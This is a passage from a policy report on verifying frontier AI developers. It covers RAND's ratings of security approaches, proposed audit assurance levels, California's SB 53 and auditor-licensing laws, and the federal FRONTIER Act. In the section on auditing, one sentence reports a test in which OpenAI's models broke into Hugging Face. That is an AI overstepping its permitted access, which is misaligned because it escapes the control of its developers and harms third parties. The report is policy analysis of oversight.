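RAND found that when one of these four elements is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps remain. The grid's first rules show how this can happen. The requirements did not cover some equipment, so the other three elements could do little for it. RAND also recommends matching the burden to each company's risk and consulting the companies affected.

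The study then outlines and rates four ways to secure frontier AI. It covers the security of models and developers, which is only part of safety.

| Approach | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A new body in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | The General Services Administration | Medium | Medium | Medium |
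| Industry certification | A consortium with several kinds of member | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Companies, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and a different team might grade the options differently, but the order is plausible. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI resembles the third approach. In RAND's version, developers join voluntarily but must then submit to outside audits, and the consortium can withdraw a certificate and publish the reason. RAND expects such a body to set lenient requirements because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. It also thinks companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them, an advantage that critics of self-regulation tend to overlook.

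### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Verification is the least developed of the four elements for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system of private auditors with secure access to developers' unpublished information. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An audit limited to released products would have missed the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

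The word "audit" can describe anything from an afternoon with a questionnaire to months inside a company. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of practice in January 2026. The auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. The proposal recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** needs more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company's risks. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
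- **AAL-3** goes further in checking what auditors would otherwise assume. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Suppose a developer tells its auditor that it ran every required biological test on its latest model. At a low level of assurance, the auditor reads the company's test report. At a higher level, the auditor might inspect the original records and interview the staff who ran the tests. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had tested the same model it released and had not hidden a worse result. Nobody can yet do all of this reliably. Publishing the level of assurance would let readers know which kind of check they were relying on, but the auditors promised under the Joint Commitment have no such label.

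Brundage and colleagues also want to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, and staff would have to wait before moving between developers and audit firms. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, while the government would have the final say on its standards. Audit findings would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed, possibly within days.

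Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain customers if developers adopted the proposal. That doesn't make it wrong, and few other people know enough to write one.

### How SB 53 gives weight to standards

California's SB 53 requires each developer to write and follow its own rulebook, rather than creating a body like the PCAOB. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must not make materially false statements about doing so, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Fines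 run up to $1 million per violation, according to HITRUST's *Understanding California's SB 53 law for AI governance and compliance*.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law could therefore give force to a voluntary standard, but only after a developer adopts it in writing. Once a committee such as the one at INCITS publishes a standard, a developer would have reason to address it in its framework. If the developer writes that it follows the standard's testing rules and then skips a test, it has broken its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a fine.

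A developer can avoid that risk by promising less. The law's wording would arguably let a company report that it had considered the standards and found none suitable, although the California governor's office (2025) summarises the duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards, which sounds as though it must have incorporated some. Similarly, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it need not hire any.

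SB 53 also contains a clause much like the one in CIP-002. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But each developer chooses the thresholds at which it treats a model as capable of causing such an incident. A developer that set them very high could comply fully and seldom have to act. California's version is safer in one respect, because the frameworks are public and critics can compare companies' thresholds.

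The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its ASL-4 promise. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification for the change to stand.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General write further rules. Under the final version, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to adopt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this makes SB 53 too hard to update, and that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and enforce the resulting standards.

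The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, gives a reason for starting so lightly. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Much depends on how California implements the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports it deals with first. Developers have little reason to write precise frameworks later if the state accepts vague ones in the first year.

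The report also finds that California needs more organisations capable of assessing models, more complete incident reports, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate its own development. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts built on published safety frameworks.

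### Licensing the verifiers

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws through which California began to regulate AI auditors in September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must also keep their records for ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials.

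Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, much as Ohio's safe harbour does for cybersecurity. Governor Newsom has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked experts to advise by November on whether to place verifiers permanently inside the leading developers.

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so companies would no longer be free to choose what to promise. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years,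 would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could temporarily restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move discretion from developers to verifiers without removing it. The bill counts safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, and the developer chooses which one to hire. As a check, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to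 list every conceivable doubt, which would make the important ones harder to find.

The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*) and will not become law in its present form. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package, but called the process "frustratingly slow". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would override state laws such as SB 53, while Trahan's would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

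Any bill that has not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for a version like Trahan's. But they will have only 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, and too few seats in either chamber to override a presidential veto.

An earlier draft from the same two representatives would also have established CAISI in law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for work that includes writing voluntary standards and evaluating AI systems. These provisions would have made the agency harder for a later administration to close and given the government more in-house expertise.

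### Slowness, capture and the shortage of experts

The fifth version of the grid standards took effect more than seven years after Assante's letter. A delay like that would make an AI standard useless. NERC was slower than the government, taking 22 months to turn the complaint into seventeen criteria, which FERC took another 14 months to approve. By law, the SEC must decide on most proposed FINRA rules within 240 days, and Congress could set a similar limit for AI.

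Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill sets a goal and licenses competing verifiers, who can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. Competition could speed up testing, but it could also reward the least demanding verifier. Withdrawing a verifier's licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

An industry can also win over its overseers, as the Nasdaq dealers did with their association. Moving oversight to a public body doesn't end the problem. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people who had worked at the board. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019.

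AI evaluators face a more ordinary temptation because they sign contracts with the companies they assess. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, sees this as a possible conflict of interest, and that more than 200 researchers and evaluators have called for standards for their profession. Waiting periods and disclosure rules help, but the companies still pay their evaluators, just as listed companies still pay their own auditors more than 20 years after Enron. Even so, the likely alternative to an imperfect auditor is usually a company that checks itself, and collusion is riskier when a second body can punish the auditor.

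The shortage of experts is harder to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. The people who might solve this are few and in demand. By the time Carnegie published its report, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser had gone to OpenAI.

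Industry-funded bodies can pay inspectors more than a government agency can, but INPO found it cheaper to borrow engineers from other plants for its inspections. These engineers know the work and bring what they learn back to their own plants. Nuclear operators can share knowledge this way because most of them sell electricity in different places and so don't compete. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic, by contrast, would see the details that Anthropic removed from METR's report to keep them from other developers. Borrowed inspectors for AI would therefore have to come mostly from universities, government laboratories and people who have left the industry, and someone would have to pay them enough to keep them from joining or returning to AI companies.
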